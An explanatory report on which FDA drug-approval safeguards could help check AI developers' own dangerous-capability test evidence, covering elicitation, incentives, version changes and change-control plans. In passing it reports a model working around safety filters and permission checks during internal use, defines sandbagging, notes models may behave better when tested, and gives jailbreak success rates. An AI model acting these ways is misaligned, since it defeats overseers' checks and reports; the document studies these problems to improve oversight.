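# Which drug-approval safeguards work for checking AI developers' capability evidence

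## How drug companies and AI developers test their own products

A dangerous capability test measures whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems unaided. Developers, the companies that train the models, run most of these tests themselves and report the results. Drug regulation has worked in a similar way for decades. A sponsor, the company that runs or pays for a drug's trials, produces the evidence and submits it to a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Because the FDA relies on sponsors for evidence, it has added safeguards. The similarity between the two fields has led some people to propose an "FDA for AI".

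### One drug, from laboratory to pharmacy

A company with a new pill for high blood pressure first tests it in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving it to people, the company must send the FDA an application with the animal results, manufacturing details and the protocol, which is the written plan for the trial. Reviewers then have 30 days to review the application, according to the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research. They can let the trial begin, or they can delay or stop it with a clinical hold if, for instance, volunteers would face unreasonable risk. Holds are rare. More often, the agency sends comments on the design, which the company can ignore as long as the trial meets federal standards.

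In phase 1, researchers give the drug to between 20 and 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to learn what dose the body tolerates. In phase 2, they test it in up to several hundred patients for up to two years, but the trials are still too small to show whether the drug helps. They test that in phase 3, also called the pivotal stage, with 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. The FDA estimates that about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% of those pass phase 2, and 25 to 30% of those pass phase 3, so six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 pass all three.

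The company's researchers design phase 3 to separate the pill's effect from everything else that might change a patient's blood pressure. They compare patients on the pill with a control group, who take a placebo or an older drug. Randomization assigns patients to groups by chance, so that healthier patients do not collect in one of them. Blinding keeps patients, and usually their doctors, from knowing who is taking what, so that their hopes do not affect the measurements. The endpoint is the outcome used to judge whether the pill works, here perhaps the change in blood pressure after twelve weeks. An estimand defines the effect to be measured more precisely, for example by stating how to count a patient who stops taking the pill in week three. Blood pressure is also a surrogate endpoint, which means it stands in for the strokes and heart attacks that matter to patients but take far longer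 to count.

If the results look good, the company files a new drug application, which must include the reports, data and analyses from all its studies. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether to accept it for review. The review takes six to ten months, according to the FDA's *Step 4*. A physician and a statistician go through the clinical data, a pharmacologist reads the animal studies, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated, manipulated or withheld data. A senior official makes the decision. If the FDA doesn't approve the drug, it sends a "complete response letter" identifying what further information it needs, according to *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office for Congress. The company can then answer from existing data, run more studies or give up. Meanwhile the pill stays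 off the market. Approval power is this legal power to keep a product from sale until the evidence satisfies the regulator.

The Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* explains that oversight continues for as long as a drug is on sale. Part of the reason is that trials are often too small to reveal rare side effects. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial that gave the drug to 3,000 people would have about a three-in-four chance of including no cases. Collecting evidence of harm after a product goes on sale is called postmarket surveillance.

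### How much trial evidence the FDA now asks for

According to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, a drug normally needs two phase 3 trials, the second to guard against chance or bias in the first, but one convincing trial may be enough when a disease is rare. The law has been looser since 1997, when the FDA gained authority to approve a drug on one good trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory work on how the drug acts or data from related drugs. In February 2026, two of the agency's leaders announced that a single trial with confirmatory evidence would become the default for novel products (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*).

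The traditional argument for requiring two trials is that a worthless drug is less likely to pass both by luck. In a conventional trial, such a drug has a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial, or 250 in 10,000. If a second, independent trial must also succeed, the chance falls to 0.025 × 0.025, or about 6 in 10,000. Prasad and Makary accept this calculation but argue that it assumes companies are testing inert substances, whereas modern developers usually know a good deal about how a drug works before phase 3. Their example is the leukaemia drug imatinib. The FDA approved it in 2001 based on blood counts, a surrogate endpoint, and national death rates later vindicated the decision. They also argue that a poor control group or a dubious endpoint can produce misleading results even across two, three or four trials. That is true, but with a single trial, approval depends more heavily on one protocol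 written by the company.

The FDA was already approving many drugs on the basis of one study before it made a single pivotal trial the default for most drugs. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reviewed every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that, from 2017, approvals most commonly rested on one study. Industry sponsored a growing share of the studies, while the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research funder, supported fewer. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that former senior FDA officials had concerns about how the agency developed and announced the new default. The agency went further for rare diseases days later, when it issued draft guidance for therapies tailored to individuals, described in *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare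 Disease Drug Development* (Arnold & Porter, 2026).

By December 2026 the trade press was advising companies to plan around the one-trial standard, for instance in Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*. The blood pressure pill might still need two trials, because Prasad and Makary keep the right to ask for more than one where a drug acts on a short-term or surrogate outcome.

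### Why regulators leave the testing to companies

The FDA's drug centre does only limited research of its own and does not test the drugs it approves, partly because trials are expensive. Prasad and Makary cite estimates of $30 million to $150 million for a single pivotal trial. Most drugs that enter human trials fail, so a public tester would spend most of its budget on products that never reach the market. Under the present arrangement, the company that hopes to profit bears that loss.

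Scale is another reason drug companies test their own products. Kaplan's database lists 6,763 studies linked to novel drugs approved over nine years. The GAO counted about 100 FDA investigators for inspecting clinical research, which takes place in hospitals and clinics all over the world. The sponsor also knows the product, because its chemists made the molecule and its staff ran the animal studies. A regulator would have to relearn much of this before running its own trials. It is cheaper to put the burden of proof on the seller and employ specialists who can read the proof critically.

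All of these reasons also apply to AI, especially the last. A developer has the model, the computers to run it and the engineers who have spent months learning how to get good results from it.

### One AI model, from training to release

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two forms of one model. A system card is a document in which a developer reports a model's test results and safeguards. Fable is for general use and blocks certain work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for vetted organizations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is more than 200 pages long and is a good example of the usual sequence.

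The company first trains the model on a vast amount of text, which adjusts its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does. Further training turns the model into an assistant. During training, engineers save copies of the weights at different points, called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them snapshots). They also make a "helpful-only" version of the model without the safeguards.

Anthropic's researchers and engineers then used Mythos 5.1 extensively in their daily work before its release. A drug company needs the FDA's permission at the corresponding point, whereas Anthropic has its own review process for internal use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers internal use as well as models the company has no plans to release. Monitoring during internal use found that, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it covered, the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks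 to finish a task.

Anthropic ran most of the dangerous capability tests in-house. The tests check whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer requires extra safeguards or a halt. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new type. Anthropic wrote both definitions, and its August 2026 Risk Report records a change to the second.

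A model that refuses a question scores nothing on it even if it knows the answer, so Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only checkpoint for much of this testing. It also gave human testers a version with web search, research tools and extended reasoning. Bringing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and it often involves a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Elicitation can fall short because testers lack skill or effort, or because the model performs below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic found no sandbagging in its monitoring, but the helpful-only version occasionally refused or underperformed, and the company describes getting the most scientific help out of a model as "a challenging and error-prone process" even for experts.

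The results were mixed. On two long virology tasks the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. On virology questions with images it scored 0.58, against 0.221 for human experts. On a test that Anthropic distrusts and plans to drop, it designed DNA fragments that met every criterion for evading gene-synthesis companies' screening for only one of ten viruses. Outside experts also tried to plan attacks with the model's help and rated that help on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic also draws on uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model.

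Anthropic had no formula for reaching a verdict from these numbers. It treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and judged, "with some uncertainty", that it fell short of CB-2, mainly because it rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and made errors that only an expert would catch. Anthropic still released the model, but with safeguards for CB-1 capabilities, such as filters that check requests as they arrive. OpenAI took the same approach two days later with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release together with stronger protections.

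The research group METR is an external evaluator, a body outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its evidence. It had access to Mythos 5.1 for only ten business days to study whether the model could automate AI research. METR ran three tasks of its own and concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

After release, the developer monitors how customers use the model to find and stop harmful use. This depends on the developer keeping control of the weights, because anyone can download, change and run an open-weight model. Developers also release updates quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated November 9, ten weeks after the 5.1 card, so even a fast FDA review of 5.1 would have ended after 5.2 replaced it as the company's newest model. Developers revise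 their documents too. OpenAI (2026) revised the GPT-6 Astra system card twice in the month of its release.

| Step | New drug in the US | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First use by people | FDA must allow the trial | Anthropic's own review |
| Who designs, runs and pays for the main tests | Sponsor, within federal standards | Anthropic, for the majority |
| Standard | Safety and effectiveness, as the FDA judges them | Thresholds in Anthropic's own policies |
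| Outside check | FDA reviewers and inspectors, 6 to 10 months | External evaluators; METR had 10 business days |
| Decision to release | FDA | Anthropic |
| After release | FDA oversight while the drug is on sale | Misuse monitoring by Anthropic |

### Evidence from the party that gains by it

Drug companies and AI developers both produce the evidence about their own products and gain when the results are favourable. They can bias those results without cheating. A drug company, for example, can test its pill against a weak competitor. Prasad and Makary acknowledge that critics have faulted the FDA for accepting comparisons with drugs that American patients no longer take.

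Unlike a drug company, an AI developer usually benefits from a null result, in which the test does not detect the ability in question. A null result can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the test was too weak to reveal it. A developer that puts less work into eliciting the ability saves money and gets a more reassuring result. Trial designers call a study's power to detect a real effect its assay sensitivity, and they can check it with a positive control, a case already known to show the effect.

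The checker knows less than the company it checks. The FDA reduces this disadvantage by demanding every study and sending inspectors to the sites. METR worked mainly from scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, all provided by Anthropic. The public version of Anthropic's Risk Report omits many of the company's indicators of how far AI is speeding up its own research, because the company considers them sensitive. METR noted that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance" with Anthropic's thresholds.

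## How to judge whether a drug safeguard will work for AI

A safeguard that works for drugs relies on facts about drugs, patients and drug companies. Some of those facts hold for AI and some don't, so a general likeness between the two industries cannot tell us whether a particular safeguard will transfer. Four steps help to decide:

1. Name the failure that the safeguard prevents.
2. Name the conditions it relies on.
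3. Ask whether AI meets those conditions.
4. If it doesn't, ask what else could do the same job.

It helps to start with the failure a safeguard is meant to prevent, because two safeguards can look alike and prevent different failures. The question about substitutes matters because, even if AI lacks a condition the drug safeguard depends on, another method may still prevent the same failure.

### A worked example: child-resistant caps

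Since the 1970s, US rules have required child-resistant packaging for most prescription drugs taken by mouth, to keep small children from swallowing pills they find at home. To test a cap, the manufacturer gives it to children aged about three and a half to four. They have five minutes to open it, then watch an adult demonstrate and have five more minutes to try. The cap passes if at least 80% of the children still can't open it and at least 90% of a panel of adults aged 50 to 70 can.

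A child-resistant cap depends on the people it should stop being reliably less able to open it than the people it should let through, and on the child having little time and no tools. A child who works out the trick can't teach it to millions of others, and children of a given age don't get better at opening caps from one year to the next, so a test result stays valid for a long time.

The closest equivalent in AI is a filter or a trained refusal that stops a model from answering dangerous questions. The developer wants to stop someone planning an attack but still help a biologist working on a vaccine. Most of the conditions fail here. The attacker may be as good at writing prompts as the biologist, can try thousands of times, and can post a successful trick online. If the model is open-weight, the attacker can also retrain it until it stops refusing.

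Since ability doesn't separate the two groups, a developer could check identity instead, as a pharmacist does before handing over a controlled drug. Anthropic already does something similar by offering Mythos only to vetted organizations. The method of testing child-resistant caps is easier to adapt. A developer can pay skilled people to try to get past a filter, much as a packaging company recruits a panel of children, but it has to repeat the test because attackers learn.

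### The conditions behind drug approval

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines the conditions behind drug approval as a whole. It defines approval regulation as a regulator requiring a company to test its product before a further step, such as selling it, and using the results to decide whether to allow that step. The testing and the veto strengthen each other. The regulator can dictate how companies test because they can't sell their products without its approval, and companies test more than they otherwise would because the regulator is harder to satisfy than their own managers. Drug companies also make more money from new products than from old ones, so even a rich company will need the regulator's approval again.

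This system needs a product that the regulator can identify, which in drug regulation is usually the molecule. Thousands of patients take the same molecule, so reviewers can pool their experience. An AI model is harder to identify, because further training or a new scaffold can change what it can do, and nobody has settled how much change makes it a new model. Carpenter and Ezell also point out that a failed drug can sit on a shelf with little risk, whereas a thief could steal and use the weights of an unreleased model. A regulator might therefore want a say before training starts.

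The regulator must also be able to identify the companies. Drug development is expensive and companies patent their molecules, so regulators generally know who is developing drugs. They also know the leading AI developers, at least for now. Cheaper training could bring in many smaller developers, and the company that offers a model to the public may not be the one that trained it.

Drug regulators can usually measure the risks they care about. Researchers have studied drug-related liver damage for decades, for example, and know how to detect it and estimate how often it occurs. There is no comparable knowledge of AI risks. Developers often use red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, but the testers mostly try attacks they have already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to regulators' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe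 enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better in a test than it does in use.

Drug testing is visible to outsiders. A company must file with the FDA before giving a new drug to people, and its trials involve hospitals, doctors and statisticians. An AI developer can run a test on its own computers and tell no one. Drug development is also hard to hide, partly because insurers generally won't pay for unapproved products. Someone could train an AI model in secret, but the largest training runs need so much computing power that data center operators could notice them. Oversight is easier in an industry with a manageable number of companies, and drug regulators also get help from doctors and other professionals who enforce their own standards.

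Carpenter and Ezell think AI falls short on most of these conditions, to varying degrees. One main obstacle they see is that rigorous tests and limits on development and release are hard to enforce. The other, which they call perhaps the most important, is that catastrophic risk has no established indicators. Without such indicators, a regulator can't use the large samples and well-defined harms that drug approval depends on.

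They also say their analysis is not "an impossibility result". AI could meet the conditions later, and regulation could help, since drug trials are visible partly because the law makes companies register them. The United States built its system in stages. In 1906 it gave the government power to inspect drugs on the market and remove bad ones, in the 1930s it added review before sale, and in 1962 it required companies to prove that their drugs work. The system still has gaps. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments.

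AI has moved a little closer to these conditions since 2024. Capability thresholds such as Anthropic's CB-1 give testers a specific danger to look for, although each company still writes its own. A safeguard may need only some of the conditions. For example, a rule that developers must keep the raw records of their tests requires an inspector who can see those records, but not an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe.

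### Who gains from a careless test

Whether a safeguard works also depends on what result the company wants. A drug company must show that its drug works, and carelessness usually makes that harder. Suppose a pill lowers blood pressure by 5 points more than a placebo does, and the company tests it on 100 patients in each group. If patients' results have a standard deviation of 10 points, the trial has about a 94% chance of showing a benefit. If poor supervision lets 40% of the patients on the pill stop taking it, the average benefit falls to 3 points and that chance falls to about 56%. The company therefore has a strong financial reason to keep patients on the pill and to measure their blood pressure properly.

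A developer usually wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in one attempt out of ten when engineers give it good tools and instructions. If testers let it try 30 times, the chance that they see no success is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%. If they stop after five attempts, the chance is 59%. Weak elicitation also makes testers more likely to miss the capability. If poor tools reduce the success rate to one in fifty, the chance that they see no success in 30 attempts is 55%.

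Some drug safeguards address an error that is less worrying in AI. The FDA's traditional demand for a second trial makes it less likely that a useless drug will look effective. In AI, the more worrying error is that a dangerous model will look harmless, and repeating a test won't correct that if testers use the same poor tools both times.

The contrast between drug sponsors and AI developers has limits. Carelessness hurts a sponsor when it adds noise or dilutes the drug's measured effect, but a sponsor can still gain from bias in its favour, such as from comparing its drug with a weak one. Sponsors also sometimes want to find nothing, as AI developers do.

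Drug safety is the obvious case, because a company wants to report that its pill has no serious side effects, and it is more likely to do so if the trial is short or the doctors ask patients few questions. The company does have an incentive to run the trial well, since the same trial often measures both safety and benefit, and a sloppy one risks weakening the evidence that the drug works. But the company can still measure a benefit such as lower blood pressure carefully and side effects carelessly, so regulators can't rely on that incentive alone.

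In 2008, after a dispute over whether an existing diabetes drug caused heart attacks, the FDA adopted a stronger safeguard for new ones. It told companies to show, before approval, that a new drug's risk of heart attacks and similar events was less than 1.8 times the risk in the comparison group. The entire 95% confidence interval, the range of risks reasonably compatible with the data, had to fall below that limit. A small trial produces a wide interval and will probably fail this test even if the drug is harmless, so companies had a reason to collect more data.

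AI testers could report their results in the same way. After 30 independent failures, they can rule out a success rate above about 10% with 95% confidence. After five failures, they can rule out only a rate above about 45%. A developer that had to prove the rate was below 10% would therefore fall short if it stopped after five attempts. The calculation applies only to the model with the tools the testers gave it, so it wouldn't reveal poor elicitation. Testers also need positive controls to detect that.

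Non-inferiority trials, in which a company tries to show that a new drug is not worse than an established one by more than a set margin, come even closer to the situation in AI. Suppose the established pill lowers blood pressure by 10 points, the new one lowers it by 5, and the margin is 4. The new pill should fail because the difference is 5 points. But if 40% of the patients in both groups stop taking their pills, the average reductions shrink to 6 and 3 points. The difference is now 3, and a large enough trial will wrongly find the new pill acceptable. Regulators therefore ask for evidence of assay sensitivity, which is a trial's ability to distinguish an effective drug from a less effective one. They also expect the company to justify the margin using earlier trials in which the established drug beat a placebo.

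Drug regulators have decades of experience with the same incentive problem. Their rules on safety and non-inferiority are a better starting point for checking a null result than their rules on proving that a drug works.

AI developers also have a commercial reason to show that their models are capable, because customers pay for models that write good software. This discourages careless testing when a dangerous skill is close to one that customers want. For example, finding a flaw in a program to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to break in. The incentive to test carefully is weaker for skill at planning a biological attack, which no legitimate customer wants, although some of the underlying biology is useful in medicine.

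A developer can also assign its best engineers to the tests it advertises and fewer engineers to the tests for danger. An outside checker could look for this by comparing how the two kinds of test were run. If the developer gave a model the best available scaffold and many attempts at a coding benchmark, but a basic scaffold and one attempt at a hacking test, it should have to explain why.

Developers sometimes report results that count against them, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests raised concerns about whether it followed instructions and stayed within its permissions, according to IT之家's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese news report. The incentive therefore doesn't determine every result. But Anthropic and OpenAI could still release Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra with added safeguards. If a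 regulator could keep a model off the market because of such results, the developer would gain much more from a null result. Approval power would encourage better testing only if the regulator treated a weak test as a failure to prove safety.

### The debate over an "FDA for AI"

The idea of an FDA for AI is older than the current models. In 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing that he would create an agency to license AI projects above a certain level of capability. In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said the government was considering an order under which some models would reach the public only after "they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug" (Fortune, 2026).

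IT之家 reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, compared AI companies to drug companies on a podcast in October 2026. He said that a drug company has to convince the FDA before it sells a new drug, which takes a great deal of work and something like a billion dollars, and that AI companies should face at least a similar requirement. He thinks this is urgent because people are already using AI to improve AI, and he speculated that the situation could become much worse within a year or two. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) emphasized that he doesn't expect AI development to stop and wants companies to bear the burden of proof as it continues.

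The fullest case for this approach is the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts. The British institute compared foundation models, the general models on which other companies build products, with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. It found the models at least as complex and novel, with risks that could be just as severe, and recommended that regulators approve them before sale. It argued that approval should come after a risk can be identified but before it can spread. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that the largest projects need approval before training as well as before release.

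In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *An FDA for AI?*, Connor Dunlop, who co-wrote *Safe before sale*, explained the burden of proof by contrasting an approval system with the UK's AI Safety Institute. Companies had agreed to give the institute's staff early access to models, but the staff had to find the dangers themselves. Under an approval system, the developer would have to show that the model was safe. If the concern is a dangerous capability, the developer must also show that its test was strong enough to find that capability. Otherwise it could meet its burden of proof with the five failed attempts described above.

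The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledges that the FDA mostly judges products for narrow uses, so a similar regulator might miss a general model's unexpected abilities. It also warns that regulators may depend too much on the industry's expertise.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) gives more weight to the difficulty of evaluating general models. The American research institute, which neither supports nor opposes a new agency, argues that FDA-style checks fit applications best because a regulator can ask whether a product is safe and effective for a particular purpose. With a base model, the regulator would have to identify all the possible harms in advance. This is a good reason to evaluate a hiring tool for its use in hiring. It is less helpful for dangerous capabilities, because no company will submit a weapon-making assistant for approval. Someone has to test the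 underlying model for those capabilities, which is more manageable if they look for a few specific dangers.

AI Now Institute researchers also think the FDA model is useful for AI mainly because it makes companies produce information. Drug companies learned much of what they know about how drugs work because they needed evidence to enter the market. Requiring AI developers to document their models and tests would therefore be useful even if the regulator had no veto. But the researchers say a regulator has the most influence before a product goes on sale, since rich technology companies can treat fines as a cost of doing business.

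Critics reply that approval itself does harm. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* points to the heart drug propranolol, which reached American patients three years after European ones, and cites estimates attributing thousands of deaths a year to delays to this kind of drug. It argues that FDA officials are too cautious because the public blames them when an approved drug hurts someone but rarely notices the people who die waiting. It adds that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while an AI model may be obsolete in 10 to 15 months.

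The 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug overstates the delay that an AI regulator would have to cause, because it includes drug discovery and years of trials. The FDA's review takes six to ten months, and testers can run many tests for dangerous capabilities in days or weeks. Still, even six months would be a long wait for a model that may be obsolete in 10 to 15 months. But releasing a dangerous model too early may harm people who never used it, and nobody can recall the weights once they are public.

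Cost is a related objection, because large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than start-ups and universities can. Ada Lovelace Institute researchers share this worry and suggest lighter requirements for smaller companies. In the interview with Hendrix, Dunlop's co-author Merlin Stein cited an estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act would cost less than 2% for the most heavily regulated models, though he noted that the Act requires less than he and Dunlop propose. Dunlop added that the expense of training already favours a few large companies. If he is right, approval would add less to their advantage than critics fear. But Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in an industry with few companies, and an approval system could help keep the number small.

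*Out of Control* also objects that requiring approval for a tool that produces speech may violate the First Amendment. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, calls FDA-style approval "deeply flawed" for AI, but it grants that the FDA has an established process, whereas the US government's reviews of AI models in 2026 had no clear public standard. Some of the debate has since moved to a body like FINRA, the private organization that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration might soon agree on such a body.

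## Fixing what was tested when models keep changing

A regulator can rely on a test only if it knows which product the company tested and whether the company is selling the same one. Pills are easier to identify than AI models, but drug companies often change how they make a pill after approval, and a few have lied about which pill they tested.

### How drug law ties the evidence to one product

Besides the molecule, a drug application specifies the inactive ingredients, the factory, the manufacturing process and the limits that every batch must meet for qualities such as strength and purity. These details matter because two tablets with the same active ingredient can dissolve at different speeds or contain different impurities. If the company later wants to go beyond what the application allows, it has to tell the FDA.

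When and how it does so depends on how likely the change is to make the drug less safe or effective. The federal rule, which appears online as eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, sets out these classes:

| Potential for harm | What the company must do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | Get FDA approval before selling the changed drug | A new formula or a different sterilization method |
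| Moderate | Send the FDA the details and wait 30 days | A new container that doesn't affect the drug's quality |
| Moderate, but in a category the FDA has singled out | Send the details and start selling at once | An extra quality check or a stronger warning on the label |
| Minimal | Describe it in the next annual report | Less colouring, or a new machine of the same design |

The classes depend on a change's possible effects, so a small adjustment to sterilization can count as major. A company can strengthen a warning immediately, but it generally needs approval to weaken one. The company classifies the change first, and the FDA can overrule it within the 30 days or later order it to stop selling the changed drug. The company must assess the effects of a manufacturing change of any class before selling the drug made that way.

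Companies can also agree on tests with the FDA in advance. If the agency approves a protocol for checking a certain type of manufacturing change, it may let the company report that change in a lower class. The rule also limits what a company can change under an existing approval. For applications that rely partly on other companies' studies, a new active ingredient or a switch from a pill to an injection makes the product a different drug, which the company can't add to the existing application.

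### The generic-drug scandal and the kept sample

The maker of a generic drug doesn't have to repeat the original trials, but it has to show that its version delivers the active ingredient into the body at about the same rate and in about the same amount as the brand-name drug (bioequivalence). This is good evidence only if the laboratory actually tests the generic.

In 1989 Vitarine Pharmaceuticals admitted that it had won approval for a generic blood pressure drug by putting the brand-name drug in its own capsules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Admits Giving FDA Wrong Drug*. The study could hardly have failed, because it compared the brand-name product "to itself", as John Dingell, the congressman leading an investigation into generic drugs, put it.

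Investigators also found a 1982 letter in which a testing laboratory told another company, Bolar, that the tablets it had sent appeared to be the brand-name antidepressant they were supposed to match. The laboratory noticed this by looking at the tablets and refused to run the study until Bolar sent ones that seemed genuine. According to the Los Angeles Times' *2nd Generic Drug-Switching Case Reported*, officials said that the drug Bolar eventually sold was real, but the FDA did not learn of the letter until seven years after it was written.

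A third company, Par, deceived an FDA inspector. The inspector had asked for a sample from the batch used in a bioequivalence study, and an executive supplied tablets from a different batch. Citeline's *PAR's GENERIC VERSION OF MAXZIDE RECALLED JULY 24 DUE TO SAMPLE SWITCH* reports two theories about the motive. Dingell suspected the original sample was the brand-name drug in disguise, while the FDA thought it might have lacked an ingredient.

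The FDA responded in 1990 with a rule requiring laboratories to keep samples of the drugs they compare, and made it final in 1993. FDA's *Retention of Bioavailability and Bioequivalence Testing Samples* (1993) explains the details. Whoever runs the study keeps the samples, so when a company hires an outside laboratory, the laboratory keeps them. Some companies wanted to store the samples themselves, but the FDA refused because that would let them swap or alter the pills. The laboratory also chooses the samples at random from the company's shipment, so the company can't send one product for testing and another for storage.

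The laboratory must keep the samples for at least five years after approval. Companies objected that many pills would expire before then. The FDA replied that an expired pill can still show whose product it is, because generic and brand-name versions usually contain different fillers and binders. If a company or laboratory refuses to hand over samples, the FDA can deny approval or withdraw it.

Compliance has been poor. FDA's *Handling and Retention of BA and BE Testing Samples* (2024) describes missing samples as a frequent finding at inspections. Many laboratories had sent the samples back to the drug company, which defeats the purpose of the rule. Some doctors who ran studies in their own clinics didn't realize the rule applied to them. Nobody can check for fraud when a sample is missing, though a missing sample doesn't prove fraud. Even retained samples can't show that the pills in pharmacies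 still match the ones in the study, and ProPublica found that the FDA rarely tests generic drugs for quality problems.

### What can change a model's abilities after a test

A developer can change a model much faster than a drug company can change a pill, and its customers can change how it behaves too. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show how large the effects can be:

- Further training can add new abilities. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in January 2025 that training a model by rewarding correct answers raised its score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%.
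- A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer or customer gives the model. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, cite an audit of software that writes doctors' notes, in which an AI judge checked possible errors. Changing only the judge's instruction raised the share of errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.
- Tools let a model look things up or run programs. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 20.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, and 24.9% with web browsing and a tool for running code.
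- A better scaffold can get more out of the same weights. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 62.3% of the problems on a software test in February 2025, and 70.3% with a scaffold that made several attempts and chose among them.
- More computing time per answer also helps. DeepSeek's model went from 71.0% to 86.7% when researchers had it answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer.
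- Removing safeguards exposes abilities that the model already has. In early 2025, Anthropic tried 10,000 attack prompts on a model with special filters and 4.4% succeeded. Without the filters, 86% did.

These figures show that a model's name is a poor description of what someone tested, but they come from different tests and models, so they don't show which kind of change matters most. Abou Mrad and colleagues, writing about AI judges in medicine, likewise count a vendor's update as a new version even if the product name stays the same. They recommend fixing the whole configuration before testing, including the prompts, tools and text-generation settings.

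OpenAI's o3 is a well-documented case in which the tested and released versions of a model differed. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3, given generous computing time, had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. After OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch AI, the research group that created FrontierMath, tested the released model and found that it solved about 10%.

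Several things could explain the difference. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, more computing time or a different set of problems. An OpenAI employee also said the company had optimized the released version for speed and everyday use. The organization behind ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles, found a similar drop. The December version had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing time, while the released version scored 53% on its medium setting. The organization described the two versions as materially different systems.

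There is no sign that OpenAI was trying to deceive anyone as Vitarine did, and its December chart included a lower score close to Epoch AI's. The tested version was also stronger than the released one, which would be the safer kind of mismatch in a dangerous capability test. Testing a weaker version is more worrying. For example, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only checkpoint for much of its biology testing of Mythos 5.1, so those results would miss any ability the model gained in later training.

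### Approving changes before they happen

The FDA faced a similar problem with medical software. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A company that changes its device must often apply again, which is awkward if it wants to retrain an AI program on new data. In 2019 the FDA therefore proposed predetermined change control plans, which let it review future changes when it reviews the device.

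According to Healthcare Dive, a company uses its plan to describe the changes it intends to make, explain how it will check that the changed device is still safe and effective, and assess the benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells a program that spots strokes on brain scans. It might propose to retrain the program on images from new brands of scanner, and to release the new version only if it still finds at least 90% of the strokes in a fixed set of scans. If the FDA authorizes the plan and the new version passes, the company can release it without another application. It couldn't use the plan to start diagnosing tumours, because changes must stay within the device's intended use.

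The FDA issued *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* in 2024 and updated the guidance in August 2025, as the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) reports. The British regulator, the MHRA, also supports such plans, but its *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* says that UK regulations don't yet include them. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reported that a study of AI-enabled devices from 2023 to 2025 found plans for only a minority of manufacturers. The approach is promising, but there isn't much experience to learn from yet.

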